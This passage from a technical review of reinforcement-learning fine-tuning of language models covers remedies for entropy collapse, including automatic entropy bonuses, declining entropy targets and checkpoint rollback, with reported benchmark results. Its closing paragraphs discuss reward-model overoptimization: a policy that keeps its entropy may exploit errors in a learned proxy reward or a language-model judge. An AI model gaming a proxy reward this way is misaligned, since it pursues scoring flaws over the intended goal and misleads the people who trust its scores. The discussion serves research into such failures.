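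### Remedies that lengthen a run

The simplest remedy is an entropy bonus, but its size is hard to choose because entropy rises rapidly if the bonus is too large, and nothing changes if it is too small. He and colleagues therefore set a target entropy and adjust the bonus automatically. In Jin and colleagues' version, the bonus grows a little at each step while entropy is below the target and switches off when entropy is above it. He and colleagues report that entropy then stays above the target and that test performance improves steadily. Their 32-billion-parameter model's average score on two competitions and a coding benchmark rose from 57.8 to 72.8 percent, although the whole training recipe contributed to that gain.

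Both groups found that entropy also falls faster when each batch of samples is reused for several updates. Jin and colleagues prevented the collapse by letting one update raise a token's probability by up to 28 percent instead of 20. Less varied training data made the collapse worse, though a model trained on about 600 problems performed about as well as one trained on 17,000.

Holding entropy at a fixed level can fail in very long runs. Li and colleagues control entropy by choosing which samples to learn from. When entropy is too low, they train only on responses with negative advantages, which tends to raise it, and when it is too high they do the reverse. With a constant target of 0.5, training became unstable after about 200,000 samples. By then the policy was usually right, so there were very few wrong responses for the steps meant to raise entropy. Lowering the target steadily from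 about 0.6 to 0.1 avoided the instability.

As a result, the gains lasted longer. Under plain GRPO, a 4-billion-parameter model's score on a mathematics benchmark rose from 75.2 percent after 100,000 samples to 76.6 percent after 400,000. With the declining target, it rose from 76.9 to 79.9 percent. On the harder 2025 AIME, plain GRPO fell from 9.9 to 9.4 percent, while the run with the declining target rose from 13.1 to 16.2 percent. Clip-Cov was slightly ahead on the first benchmark at 300,000 samples, then fell from 79.7 to 77.5 percent as its entropy rose sharply. Its AIME score was still improving, so this failure was much milder than the one Yu and colleagues saw.

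Tai and colleagues train a 9-billion-parameter agent that answers research questions by searching the web for up to 75 turns. Generating one batch of training data takes about 25 minutes. If entropy drops while the average score stays flat for a sustained period, their system returns to the last checkpoint before the collapse and resumes with a stronger entropy bonus and a learning rate reduced by a quarter. In their main run, it returned to step 20. Entropy eventually recovered, KL grew more slowly, and validation performance ended higher than in the original continuation from that step.

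That is one rescue, followed for only five steps, and two settings changed at once, so it is weak evidence about which change mattered. The reward also differs from the others in this group. A language model judge compares each answer with a reference answer and can give partial credit, and the training adds small bonuses and penalties for behaviour such as repeated searches. The reward could therefore differ somewhat from the truth, but Tai and colleagues did not set out to measure that gap.

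With a learned reward model, these remedies could bring back the decline in gold reward that collapse prevents. A policy frozen on typical text has in effect stopped early, while one that keeps its entropy can continue to move. If its entropy stays constant, its KL grows only as its text becomes less probable under the initial policy. In the 200-token example, a policy with an entropy of 1 nat per token reaches 200 nats of KL when its average surprisal under the initial policy is 2 nats per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 1 in 7. Randomness does not protect the policy from the proxy's errors either. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* reports severe overoptimization in a policy that received a bonus for random outputs.
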